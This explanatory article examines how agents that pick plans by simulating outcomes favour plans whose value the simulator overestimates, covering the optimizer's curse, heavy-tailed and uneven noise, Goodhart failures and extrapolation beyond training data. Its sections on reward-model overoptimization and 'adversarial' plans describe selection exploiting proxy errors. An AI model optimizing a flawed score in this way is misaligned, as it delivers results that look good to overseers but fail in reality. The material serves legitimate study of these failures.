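# Random noise and systematic simulator error when an agent selects unusual plans

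## How an agent chooses a plan by simulating outcomes

Some AI agents, such as robot arms and programs that play games or operate websites, choose a plan by predicting what would happen if they carried it out. They make these predictions with a simulator, which researchers usually call a world model. Engineers train it on recorded situations, the actions someone took in them, and what followed. The agent can then try hundreds of plans in simulation and carry out only the one with the best predicted outcome, which avoids the damage that testing bad plans in the real world could cause. However, this way of choosing favours plans whose outcomes the simulator has overestimated.

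### The planning loop

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup across a table onto a tray. It could grip the cup by the rim or the handle, push it along the table, or toss it. Each of these is a candidate plan, an action or sequence of actions the agent could choose. Some procedure proposes the candidates, and the simulator runs each one forward from the current situation. Each run is called a rollout. A scoring rule assigns the rollout a number, called the plan's predicted value, and the agent executes the plan with the highest predicted value.

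The agent executes its plan in the reference environment, which is either the real world or a hand-written physics or rules engine that stands in for it. Many papers call that engine the simulator, which makes them confusing to compare. A plan's true value is how well it works in the reference environment. When chance affects the outcome, one execution isn't enough to determine that value, so Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, define the value of an action as the average usefulness of its possible outcomes. For the cup, that could be the share of many attempts that end with the cup standing on the tray.

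*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a loop of this kind on real robot arms. The researchers supplied photographs of the cup at three stages, first held in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. At every step, the planner sampled gripper movements, predicted the result of each, and scored it by the distance between the prediction and the relevant photograph, so lower scores were better. The arm made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the loop repeated. Planning one movement took about 16 seconds, and the arm put the cup in place in 80% of trials, with ten trials in each of two labs. Papers that score plans this way call the score a plan's predicted cost, which is the predicted value used in other papers with the sign reversed.

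The planner chose its movements with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many plans, keeps the few that score best, samples new ones around them, and repeats. It drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds, so it scored 8,000 candidates for every movement. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines CEM planners in which the agent executes the average of the plans kept in the last round, even though the simulator has never scored that average.

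Best-of-N selection is simpler. The agent draws N candidate plans, scores each, and executes the one with the highest predicted value. The candidates often come from a policy, a model that outputs sensible actions directly. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), five versions of a robot policy propose movements, a simulator generates a video of each, and a learned estimator of success picks the one to execute. A policy's proposals are mostly relevant to the task, so a few are enough. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that success across seven tasks stopped improving beyond sixteen candidates, whereas CEM on its own samples hundreds or thousands.

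How much an agent can gain by choosing well depends on the candidate plans available. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, used a physics engine to return a simulated kitchen robot to each of 48 recorded moments and execute sixteen candidates from each. Picking at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, while always picking the candidate that turned out best would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. At 42 of the 48 moments, the sixteen candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so prediction errors could not have changed the result, and the whole difference between the two success rates came from the other six moments.

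### Three kinds of simulator

A video generator takes the current camera picture and a plan, and produces a video of the robot carrying out the plan. A separate rule then scores the video. In one task, Kim's team measure how far the tip of a robot arm ends up from its target. These generators usually start from random noise, so the same plan can yield a different video each time. They are also slow. In the robot experiments of *V-JEPA 2*, a video generator named Cosmos needed four minutes to plan one movement, even though it tried only a tenth as many candidate plans per round as V-JEPA 2's own model.

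*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines language-model simulators as models that take the current state and a candidate action and write out the next state as text, such as the next web page, the output of a command, or a user's reply. Before clicking a button marked "Cancel", a shopping agent can get a description of the page the click would open. Some of these simulators write only what changes, since a click leaves most of a long page unchanged. Repeated runs can differ here too, because language models normally sample their words.

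A latent simulator predicts the outcome of a plan as a list of numbers, called features, instead of a picture. An encoder computes the features of a camera image, and the simulator predicts what those features will be after the plan. The planner then compares the prediction with the features of a goal image. The robot arm with the cup used a simulator of this kind, as does the more recent *RoboJEPA* (2026). Many latent simulators are deterministic, meaning the same image and plan always give the same prediction. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) compare two deterministic simulators, LeWM and SMWM, with their own Normalizing-Flow World Model, which samples from a range of possible futures.

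### Four errors in a predicted value

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a plan as the cost of its real outcome plus a prediction error. Splitting that error according to how it behaves gives four terms:

Pᵣ(a) = T(a) + c + nᵣ(a) + f(a) + x(a)

Here Pᵣ(a) is the predicted value of plan a in rollout r, and T(a) is its true value. The term c is an offset shared by all plans, as when a scoring rule scores every plan five points too high. The term nᵣ(a) is sampling noise, which is prediction error that the simulator draws anew each time it runs a plan. It averages out to about zero over many rollouts of the same plan.

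The other two terms are fixed error, which recurs whenever the same simulator scores the same plan. The term f(a) varies from plan to plan without pattern, a little high for one grip and a little low for another. The term x(a) is extrapolation error, which arises because a plan is unlike those in the simulator's training data. How large it can grow depends on support, also called coverage, which is how well the training data represent the situations and actions that a plan involves. The cup-moving arm's simulator learned from about 62 hours of robot video, and its developers capped each sampled movement at about 13 centimetres because larger ones were relatively unlike its training data. A toss would far exceed that cap.

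All four terms cover mistakes in the scoring rule as well as in the simulator itself. Li and colleagues tested their Normalizing-Flow World Model on a task in which a robot puts a mug on a plate, with 50 candidate plans in each of 50 scenes. The plan it ranked first succeeded 46% of the time. When the researchers replaced the predicted end states with the actual ones, the figure rose only to 54%. Even with perfect prediction, the scoring rule can give a successful plan a poor score because its end state looks unlike the goal image.

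Some invented numbers for the cup, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how the terms combine in a single rollout of each plan:

| Plan | True value | Shared offset | Sampling noise | Patternless fixed error | Extrapolation error | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the rim | 80 | +5 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 76 |
| Grip the handle | 70 | +5 | +7 | +2 | 0 | 84 |
| Push along the table | 60 | +5 | −2 | +6 | 0 | 69 |
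| Toss onto the tray | 5 | +5 | +1 | −2 | +80 | 89 |

The shared offset c doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses, because the agent only compares plans with one another and c cancels in the difference between two predicted values. Subtracting 5 from every row, for example, leaves the order unchanged. Jia and colleagues make this point about their error term, and Kim and colleagues account for it in their measure of simulator error by first subtracting the average error over the available actions. The offset does matter when the agent compares the chosen plan's predicted value with something outside the list, such as a fixed threshold below which it should stop and ask a person, or when someone reads that value as a forecast.

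Everything else in the table can change the choice. With a single rollout of each plan, the toss scores highest, at 89, although it almost never works. If the agent averages many rollouts of each plan, the sampling noise disappears, but the toss still beats the rim, its nearest rival, by 88 to 82, a slightly wider margin than before. Without the toss, a single rollout of each plan favours the handle over the rim, 84 to 76, while averaging correctly puts the rim ahead, 82 to 77.

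### Two senses of "random"

People call prediction errors random for two different reasons. An error can vary across repeated simulations of one plan, as when the handle grip's error is +7 in one run and −3 in the next. Or it can vary across plans with no visible pattern, like the entries in the column of patternless fixed error, but stay the same every time the simulator scores a given plan.

A deterministic simulator has no sampling noise, so a thousand rollouts of one plan give no more information than one. Its errors are random only across plans. A planner that uses this simulator may still choose different plans in different searches. For example, CEM draws its candidate plans at random, so the candidates change between searches while the simulator's error for each plan stays the same.

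If a simulator samples its outcomes, running it repeatedly on the same plan shows how much of its error is random noise that changes from run to run. *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026) describes a similar test on robot video models. The researchers held the starting scene fixed, generated several futures from different random seeds, and compared the spread among those futures with the spread between scenes. The seeds accounted for a much smaller share of the variation in the robot's actions than of the variation in the videos. Noise that is obvious in the videos may therefore have little effect on what the robot does.

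Chance in the world is a further complication. In Teleport, a navigation task from Li and colleagues' study of the Normalizing-Flow World Model, walking through a doorway sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. A plan that always works from one place and never from the other has a true value of 50%. A perfect sampling simulator would show success in some rollouts and failure in others, so the score from any single rollout would be off by 50 points, entirely because of sampling noise. The deterministic LeWM and SMWM at first predicted a position between the two destinations, where the agent never arrives. This is a fixed error that recurs on every run.

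### Which error made the winner win

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two terms for imperfect targets in general that also fit this scheme. Regressional selection means choosing partly on error that is unrelated to a plan's true value, so the chosen plan tends to turn out worse than predicted. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and both sampling noise and patternless fixed error produce it. Extremal selection means choosing plans from a region where the usual relation between predicted and true value no longer holds, and the harm there comes from extrapolation error. The simulator can also underrate an unfamiliar plan, but then the agent doesn't choose it and the error goes unnoticed.

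Regressional versus extremal and fresh versus fixed are two different ways to classify simulator error. Rerunning a plan separates sampling noise from error that persists. Checking whether the plan resembles the training data separates extrapolation error from all other error. Patternless fixed error persists when a plan is rerun, as extrapolation error does, but it can occur even when the plan resembles the training data. An engineer who reruns the winning plan and sees the same high score may therefore conclude that the search has strayed beyond the training data when the cause is ordinary error on a familiar plan. An ensemble, meaning several separately trained simulators whose predictions engineers average or compare, can help because patternless errors will probably differ somewhat between simulators. It helps less if all the simulators learned from the same data and lack the same experience.

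A high score alone doesn't show that a plan is good. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) makes this point about predicted costs, which can be low because the candidate is good or because the model underestimates its cost. When the model is wrong, the next step is to find out which error put the winning plan first. The handle grip outscored the rim grip because of sampling noise, and the toss outscored both because of extrapolation error, but the scores of 84 and 89 don't show which error was responsible in each case.

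## How choosing the best prediction rewards random error

In the cup example, a single lucky rollout put the handle grip ahead of the better rim grip. This can happen even if the simulator has no general bias towards handles. If its forecasts are right on average across all plans, they will still be too high on average for the plans an agent chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value and recommend the top one.

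### Unbiased predictions still overstate the winner

A simulator is unbiased if its errors on each plan average zero. Suppose an unbiased simulator scores three plans that are all truly worth 0, and its errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The prediction for any plan picked in advance is right on average. But the highest of the three predictions averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan should expect to fall short of the forecast by 0.85. The expected shortfall is 1.03 with four plans and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints these figures from Smith and Winkler and gives a short proof that the effect is general.

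The proof compares the winner w with the truly best plan b. The winner's overstatement is P(w) − T(w), its predicted value minus its true value. This is at least P(w) − T(b), because b is worth at least as much as w, and that is at least P(b) − T(b), because w has the highest prediction. The last quantity is the simulator's error on the best plan. Which plan is truly best doesn't depend on the predictions, so this error averages zero, and the winner's overstatement must average zero or more. The errors don't need to be normal or independent of one another.

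Real differences between plans make the overstatement smaller. If the three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and the winner's average overstatement falls to 0.54. With values of −2, 0 and 2, those figures become 92% and 0.21. Smith and Winkler's original article gave the two overstatements as 0.22 and 0.05, and reprints still do, but their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traced those numbers to an error in their simulation. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that, for options whose scores build up over many random steps, the bias is likewise largest when the options are equally good, and real differences can only reduce it.

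The old figures are close to a different quantity, the gap between the winner's prediction and the true value of the best plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, reports that both gaps are used to define the winner's curse. It distinguishes them from regret, the true value an agent loses by not choosing the best plan. Regret depends only on which plan the agent picks, so in the example with three equal plans it is zero even though the forecast is 0.85 too high.

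The size of the overstatement also depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose a simulator scores two equally good plans, each either 10 points too high or 10 too low with equal probability, and the agent picks the plan with the higher score. If the errors are independent, at least one plan scores too high 75% of the time, and the chosen plan's score is 5 points too high on average. If the errors always have the same sign, both scores shift together and the average overstatement is zero. If they always have opposite signs, the agent always picks the overrated plan, so the overstatement is 10 points.

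### The normal case

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the prediction errors follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The errors are independent of each other and of the true values. The average true value of plans with a given prediction P is then

E[T | P] = μ + h(P − μ), where h = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This follows from a standard property of jointly normal variables. The average of one, given the other, changes linearly with the other, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the observed variable. The covariance of T and P is τ², because the error is uncorrelated with T, and the variance of P is τ² + σ². The slope is therefore h = τ²/(τ² + σ²), which statisticians call the shrinkage factor because it shrinks a prediction towards the mean. If τ and σ are equal, h is one half, and a plan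 with a predicted score 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average.

The winner of N plans has the highest of N normally distributed predictions. Write κ for the average highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's averages are then:

- predicted value: μ + κ√(τ² + σ²)
- true value: μ + κτ² / √(τ² + σ²)
- overstatement: κσ² / √(τ² + σ²)

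The table below sets μ to 0 and both standard deviations to 1. The last column shows what an agent with a perfect simulator would get.

| Candidates | Rollouts per plan | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 9 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 2.51 |

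With one rollout per plan, the winner's true value is half of what the simulator predicts, whatever the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 widens the shortfall from 1.77 to 2.29, but it also raises the winner's true value by 0.52, so the larger search is still worthwhile if rollouts take little compute. An agent that judged its search by the size of the shortfall would wrongly conclude that it should consider fewer plans. The search captures 71% of the achievable gain, τ/√(τ² + σ²), however many candidates there are.

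These gains grow slowly with N because κ does. The chance that a standard normal draw exceeds a large x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the highest of N draws should lie near the x where N times that chance equals 1, which is about √(2 ln N). When all plans are equally good, τ is zero and the overstatement is about σ√(2 ln N), the figure Jia and colleagues give for planners based on visual simulators. This approximation is for large N. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that for four candidates √(2 ln N) is 1.67, while the correct value of κ is 1.03. For 100 candidates, √(2 ln N) is still too high, at 3.03 instead of 2.51.

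Jia and colleagues also prove that the average regret is at most 2σ√(2 ln N) when the errors have mean zero, are independent of the true values, and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. In the example with 100 plans, that limit is 6.07 and the actual regret is 0.73. The limit is loose because it covers even the least favourable set of true values. It also applies only if the list of candidates is fixed independently of the errors. The cross-entropy method breaks that condition because it samples new plans around those that scored well, so the researchers treat their result as a guide for such planners, not a guarantee.

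Hu and Tang tested the shrinkage formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four rewrites. The one that scored best on a small set of questions won, and other questions were used to measure how good it really was. Each question, like a rollout, gave one noisy measurement of an option's value. With 16 questions for choosing, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula predicted that fraction with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because the true effects then no longer followed a bell curve.

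Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior expectation, which in the normal case means multiplying the estimate by h. An agent that has scored 100 plans once each would then report 1.77 for the winner instead of 3.55, and this forecast is right on average. But it would still execute the same plan, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Demski and Garrabrant point out more generally that such a correction removes the predictable disappointment without necessarily improving the choice.

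In one example, accounting for measurement error improves the choice of plan. The plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A plan that scores 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, while one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so an agent that understands the error should pick the plan with the lower score.

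### Averaging rollouts

To reduce sampling noise an agent can simulate each plan several times and average the scores. If single rollouts have sampling noise with standard deviation σₙ, and the simulator's fixed errors on these plans have standard deviation σ_f, then the error variance left after R rollouts is

σ² = σ_f² + σₙ² / R.

In the last row of the table, all the error is sampling noise, so averaging nine rollouts per candidate cuts its standard deviation from 1 to one third. The winner's predicted value drops from 3.55 to 2.64 while its true value rises from 1.77 to 2.38, so the agent gets a better plan and a more accurate prediction. This improvement is bigger than the one from increasing the number of candidates to 1,000, and it uses slightly fewer rollouts (900 instead of 1,000).

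The best way to split a fixed budget usually lies between simulating many plans once and simulating a few plans many times. With 900 rollouts and the same noise, simulating 900 plans once each yields a winner worth about 2.27, simulating 300 plans three times each yields about 2.49, and simulating 100 plans nine times each yields about 2.38. As the noise grows, the best split shifts towards fewer plans with more simulations of each.

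Extra rollouts help less if part of the error is fixed. Suppose half of the error variance in the example is sampling noise and the other half is patternless fixed error. Nine rollouts then raise the winner's true value only to 2.01, and no number of rollouts can raise it above 2.05.

Fixed error also makes the shrinkage correction too small. An engineer can estimate σₙ from the scatter among repeated rollouts of one plan, then subtract that noise from the spread of scores across plans to estimate τ. Fixed error doesn't show up in the scatter, so this method counts it as real differences between plans. In the half-and-half case with very many rollouts, the engineer would find no noise left to correct and would forecast 3.07 for a winner worth 2.05.

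### Why independent error cannot do worse than a random pick

If every plan's prediction error comes from the same distribution, regardless of the plan's true value, then choosing the plan with the best prediction does at least as well on average as picking one at random, however large the noise is. This result doesn't require normal distributions.

Let w(t) be the chance that a plan with true value t wins. If this plan's true value rises while the errors and rival plans stay fixed, its score rises by the same amount and the other scores don't change. The plan therefore still wins if it was already winning, and may win if it was losing. This holds for every combination of errors and rivals, so w(t) never falls as t rises.

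The winner's average true value is an average over plans, weighted by their chance of winning:

E[T·w(T)] / E[w(T)] = E[T] + Cov(T, w(T)) / E[w(T)].

The term E[T] is the expected true value of a plan picked at random. For any two plans with true values t and u, the product (t − u)(w(t) − w(u)) is never negative, because the plan that is worth more has at least as high a chance of winning. The covariance is half the average of this product over random pairs of plans, so it can't be negative either.

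Choosing better than at random can still be worse than doing nothing, though. Suppose all of 100 candidates would make things worse by 1 point and the noise in the predictions has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest predicted gain will then be about 1.5 points, so an agent that acts whenever the predicted gain is positive will almost certainly act and lose a point. Hu and Tang's language models were often in a similar position. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of their rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

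Applying shrinkage to the gain over doing nothing gives a stricter rule. If the average candidate has a true gain of μ, which here is negative, the agent should act only when the best predicted gain exceeds −μσ²/τ², where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and τ is that of the true gains. If μ is −1 and the two standard deviations are equal, the threshold is 1. If the true gains vary half as much, it rises to 4. Hu and Tang derive this rule for a single decision. Over whole runs, a version calibrated on earlier data did no better than keeping whichever option scored higher.

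### Heavy-tailed noise

The proof does not show that a larger N always helps, and with some kinds of noise it eventually stops helping. Suppose a simulator is exact except that each plan, good or bad, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a glitch that adds a random amount, typically hundreds of points. True values again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With ten candidates a glitch is unlikely, and the winner's true value averages 1.52. With 100 it averages 2.27. With 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one plan has glitched and won for that reason alone, so the average drops to 1.19. With 10,000 the average is about zero, because the plan with the largest glitch almost always wins, whatever its true value.

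A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the average true value of options that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold is much like raising N. They prove that if the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, the average returns to what it would be with no selection as the threshold rises. If the error has a tail lighter than an exponential, as normal noise does, and true values have no upper limit, the average grows without limit. A high score requires a high true value, a large error, or some of both. Very large errors are so improbable under normal noise that the most likely explanation of a high score includes some real value. Under heavy-tailed noise, a single very large error is a more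 likely explanation.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out cases in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as success rates might be. With exponential noise, the chosen plan's true value rises to a plateau as selection becomes stricter. The plateau is at 0.90 when the noise has a mean of 0.1. With power-law noise, the true value rises, then falls sharply and ends at 0.5, the same as a random pick. By their rule of thumb, an agent facing power-law noise should not be more selective than taking the top 14% of plans, roughly the best of seven, even if predictions and true values have a correlation of 0.99.

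They also find that among the top scorers, predicted and true value can be negatively correlated, with a coefficient as low as about −0.5, even though error and true value are independent. This is consistent with the proof above because it only concerns comparisons within the top group. To pass a threshold of 10, a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and a plan worth 1 needs at least 9. Under a power law, an error that exceeds a large bound tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the bound, so the worthless plan tends to pass the threshold by more and get the higher score. An agent that raises the threshold further loses value compared with one that uses a lower threshold, but it never does worse than picking at random. In an exchange included in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier online version of the work by Kwa and colleagues, a reader objected that ending up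 where you started is hardly a catastrophe. The authors agreed that independence rules out anything worse, but added that the starting point may itself be bad.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do get a result worse than a random pick, by letting each plan's error depend on its true value. In their heavy-tailed case, true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the worst possible plan is worth 0. For one choice of their parameters, the chance that the error exceeds x is e^(−T(x² − 1)) for a plan worth T. A plan worth 1 has practically no chance of an error above 10, while a plan worth 0.01 has a 37% chance. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from nearly worthless plans. Plans that score above 10 are worth about 0.14 on average, against 1 for a random pick, and the average falls towards 0 as the threshold rises. Because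 the negative relation between error and true value is part of the setup, the result doesn't show what heavy tails do on their own. Making the tail lighter within their family of distributions actually makes the true value fall faster.

In the normal case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze, error and true value are jointly normal with covariance γ, and the shrinkage factor becomes (τ² + γ) / (τ² + σ² + 2γ). They assume that true values vary more than errors do, which guarantees that this factor is positive, so selection still helps even when bad plans tend to get the larger errors. Without that assumption, the factor can be negative, and selection then does harm. For example, with τ = 1, σ = 2 and γ = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of predicted value.

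### Uneven noise

The size of the error can also depend on a plan's true value, even if the error averages zero for every plan. Suppose an agent considers 90 familiar plans, whose predictions have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 odd plans, whose noise has a standard deviation of 2. All 100 plans are worth 0. The best familiar plan will score about 1.2 and the best odd plan about 3.1, so an odd plan will have the highest score about 95% of the time. This does no harm, because the plans are equally good. Averaging nine rollouts would shrink both kinds of noise by the same factor, so the agent would choose an odd plan just as often, but its score would be about 1 instead of 3.

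Suppose the odd plans are worth −1 each. An odd plan still wins about 75% of the time with one rollout per plan, so the winner is worth −0.75 on average, compared with −0.10 for a random pick. The simulator is unbiased on every plan and its noise has no heavy tails, but choosing by prediction does far worse than choosing at random because the plans with the noisiest scores are also the worst ones. Here averaging helps because it shrinks the noise while the real gap of 1 point stays the same. With nine rollouts per plan, an odd plan wins about 16% of the time, which is slightly worse than a random pick. With 25 rollouts, it wins about 1% of the time.

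Uneven noise can also remove the benefit of a long search when the noisy plans are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1, plans worth between −1 and 1 have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the simulator scores all other plans exactly. Very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so the winner's true value stops growing. They put its limit at 0, but it should be 1. A plan worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach a given high score than a plan worth 0 does, and with normal noise, the higher the score, the more the noisy plans that reach it are concentrated near a value of 1. Their main point still holds, because the winner's value would grow without limit if every plan were as noisy as the middle group. Making the simulator more accurate on the best plans therefore makes a very long search worse.

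Equalizing the variance doesn't fully solve the problem either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which every plan's error has mean zero and the same variance, but the errors of worse plans have heavier tails. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit.

When some plans' scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which plan the agent chooses, because each score is multiplied by its own shrinkage factor. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a familiar plan scores 1.2 and an odd plan scores 3. The odd plan's score is noisier, so its factor is 0.2, while the familiar plan's is 0.8. The corrected forecasts are 0.96 for the familiar plan and 0.6 for the odd one, so the agent should take the familiar plan. To make this correction, the agent needs to know how noisy each plan's score is, and it can estimate the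 sampling noise from repeated rollouts. It would also need to know whether odd plans are worse on average, and rollouts from the same simulator can't be relied on for that.

When a scoring model picks the best of N language-model answers, accuracy can fall as N grows, which independent normal noise can't explain. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a learned scoring model choose among up to 512 answers to each problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Heavy-tailed independent noise could in principle cause such a decline, but Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails when they sampled the scores of two similar scoring models. They suspect that these declines come from dependence between error and true value. Yu and colleagues attribute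 the decline they measured to answers unlike those the scoring model learned from, which are more likely to appear and be chosen as N grows.

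## How search reaches plans the simulator has not learned

Prediction error on unfamiliar plans can make the chosen plan worse on average than a random pick, while error that is independent of true value can at most make the search useless. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treat regressional and extremal selection as two kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone selects for the measure. For a planning agent, the measure is the predicted value and the goal is the true value.

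Extremal failure occurs when selection leaves the region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal holds. It comes in two forms. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the learned relationship is only approximately right, and the approximation gets worse outside the observed region, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the range of the data. In the second, a change in regime, the learned relationship is correct in the observed region but a different one holds elsewhere. A robot's simulator can fail either way. Its friction value may be slightly wrong, which hardly matters in slow pushes but matters a lot in fast ones. Or it may predict sliding cups perfectly but mispredict cups that tip over, because none did in its training data.

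The taxonomy also has a causal category, for interventions that break the link between measure and goal, and an adversarial category, for other agents that exploit the measure, but neither is needed here. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial when the simulator predicts success but execution fails, even though no opponent is involved.

### Why low validation error says little

Engineers train a simulator by reducing its average prediction error on recorded steps. Suppose the recordings contain no tosses, and two simulators agree on every recorded step, but one predicts that a tossed cup lands on the tray and the other that it smashes. Both have the same training error, so the training objective does not favour the correct one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out more generally that a finite dataset specifies the learning objective on only part of the input space. Many functions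 fit the data, and which one training produces depends on factors such as the model's architecture, its random initialization and when training stops.

Validation doesn't reveal these errors, because engineers normally take the validation steps from the same recordings as the training steps. If the simulator overrates tosses by 80 points and one validation plan in 100,000 is a toss, the mistake adds only 0.064 to the mean squared error, and it adds nothing if the validation set contains no tosses.

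*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument precise. If the planner tries no kind of step more than 50 times as often as it appears in the data, the simulator's mean squared prediction error on the planner's steps is at most 50 times its error on the data. But if the planner tries steps that never appear in the data, the simulator's error on those steps can be arbitrarily large, even when its error on the data is zero. Bounds on regret also depend on whether the data contain the steps the planner tries.

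Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low test error for a learned scoring rule guarantees low regret. This is compatible with the result above if every relevant action occurs somewhere in the data, since how low the error must be then depends on how rare the rarest of these actions are. A scoring rule with a low error can still lead to large regret, which they attribute mainly to the change in distribution caused by optimization.

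The gap also appears in trained simulators. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, You et al. trained three simulators that differed only in their random seed. Their validation errors were similar, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but the success rates of agents planning with them ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs on two tasks, the rank correlation between validation error and success was 0.024. Success had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of accuracy on the states that planning reached. There were only about a dozen runs, so neither correlation is precise.

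Accuracy and success can be weakly linked for reasons other than extrapolation. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the least accurate of three versions of a navigation simulator was the best for planning towards distant goals, and attributes this to the planning objective rather than to prediction. Jia and colleagues separated these explanations on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The scoring rule ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to the actual outcomes of plans. When applied to the predicted outcomes, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so the predictions were at fault.

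### A worked example

Suppose each candidate plan has a single feature x, such as the speed of a push, measured so that proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator predicts that a plan is worth x. This is exactly right up to x = 2, where the training data end. Beyond that the cup starts to tip, and true value falls by 3 for each further unit of x:

T(x) = x if x ≤ 2, and T(x) = 2 − 3(x − 2) if x > 2.

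The agent executes the plan with the highest x. The table gives the average highest x, the true value of a plan at that x, and the executed plan's true value averaged over many searches.

| Candidates | Typical winner's x, which is also its predicted value | True value at that x | Winner's average true value | Chance that the winner is beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.22 | 21% |
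| 100 | 2.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.72 | −1.72 | almost 100% |

The winner's predicted value keeps rising with the number of candidates, but its average true value peaks at about 1.27 with around 16 candidates. Beyond roughly 160 candidates, the agent would do better picking a plan at random. The proof that selection never does worse than a random pick doesn't apply here because the error depends on true value. The error is zero for every plan up to x = 2, and it grows as plans beyond that point get worse.

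Simulating the winner again doesn't expose the error, because the simulator returns the same x every time. Testing the simulator on random proposals would also give little sign of a problem, since only 2.3% of them lie beyond 2 and the correlation between predicted and true value across all of them is 0.95. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this kind of failure may not appear in a weak search before it occurs in a stronger one.

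Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) found the same rise and fall in reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As selection by a small model's score became stricter, the large model's score for the selected answers first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection shifted the distribution of answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then checked it with up to 60,000.

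Since independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, they attributed the β term mostly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They acknowledged that other kinds of noise could also produce a decline, so the attribution is an interpretation of the curve.

### How a search gets there

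A search can reach unfamiliar plans by drawing more candidates, or by drawing candidates that are unlike the training data. The cross-entropy method usually draws its first candidates from a normal distribution, whereas recorded actions have structure. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot with eight joints. Random joint commands make it twitch, while the training data show coordinated walking.

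On four simpler tasks, a latent simulator's errors were several times larger on the planner's first candidates than on recorded action sequences. Rescaling the recorded actions to the same mean and variance as the candidates had not solved the problem, because the usual actions differ from one situation to the next. For example, a joint command that is common in one pose may never appear in the data for another.

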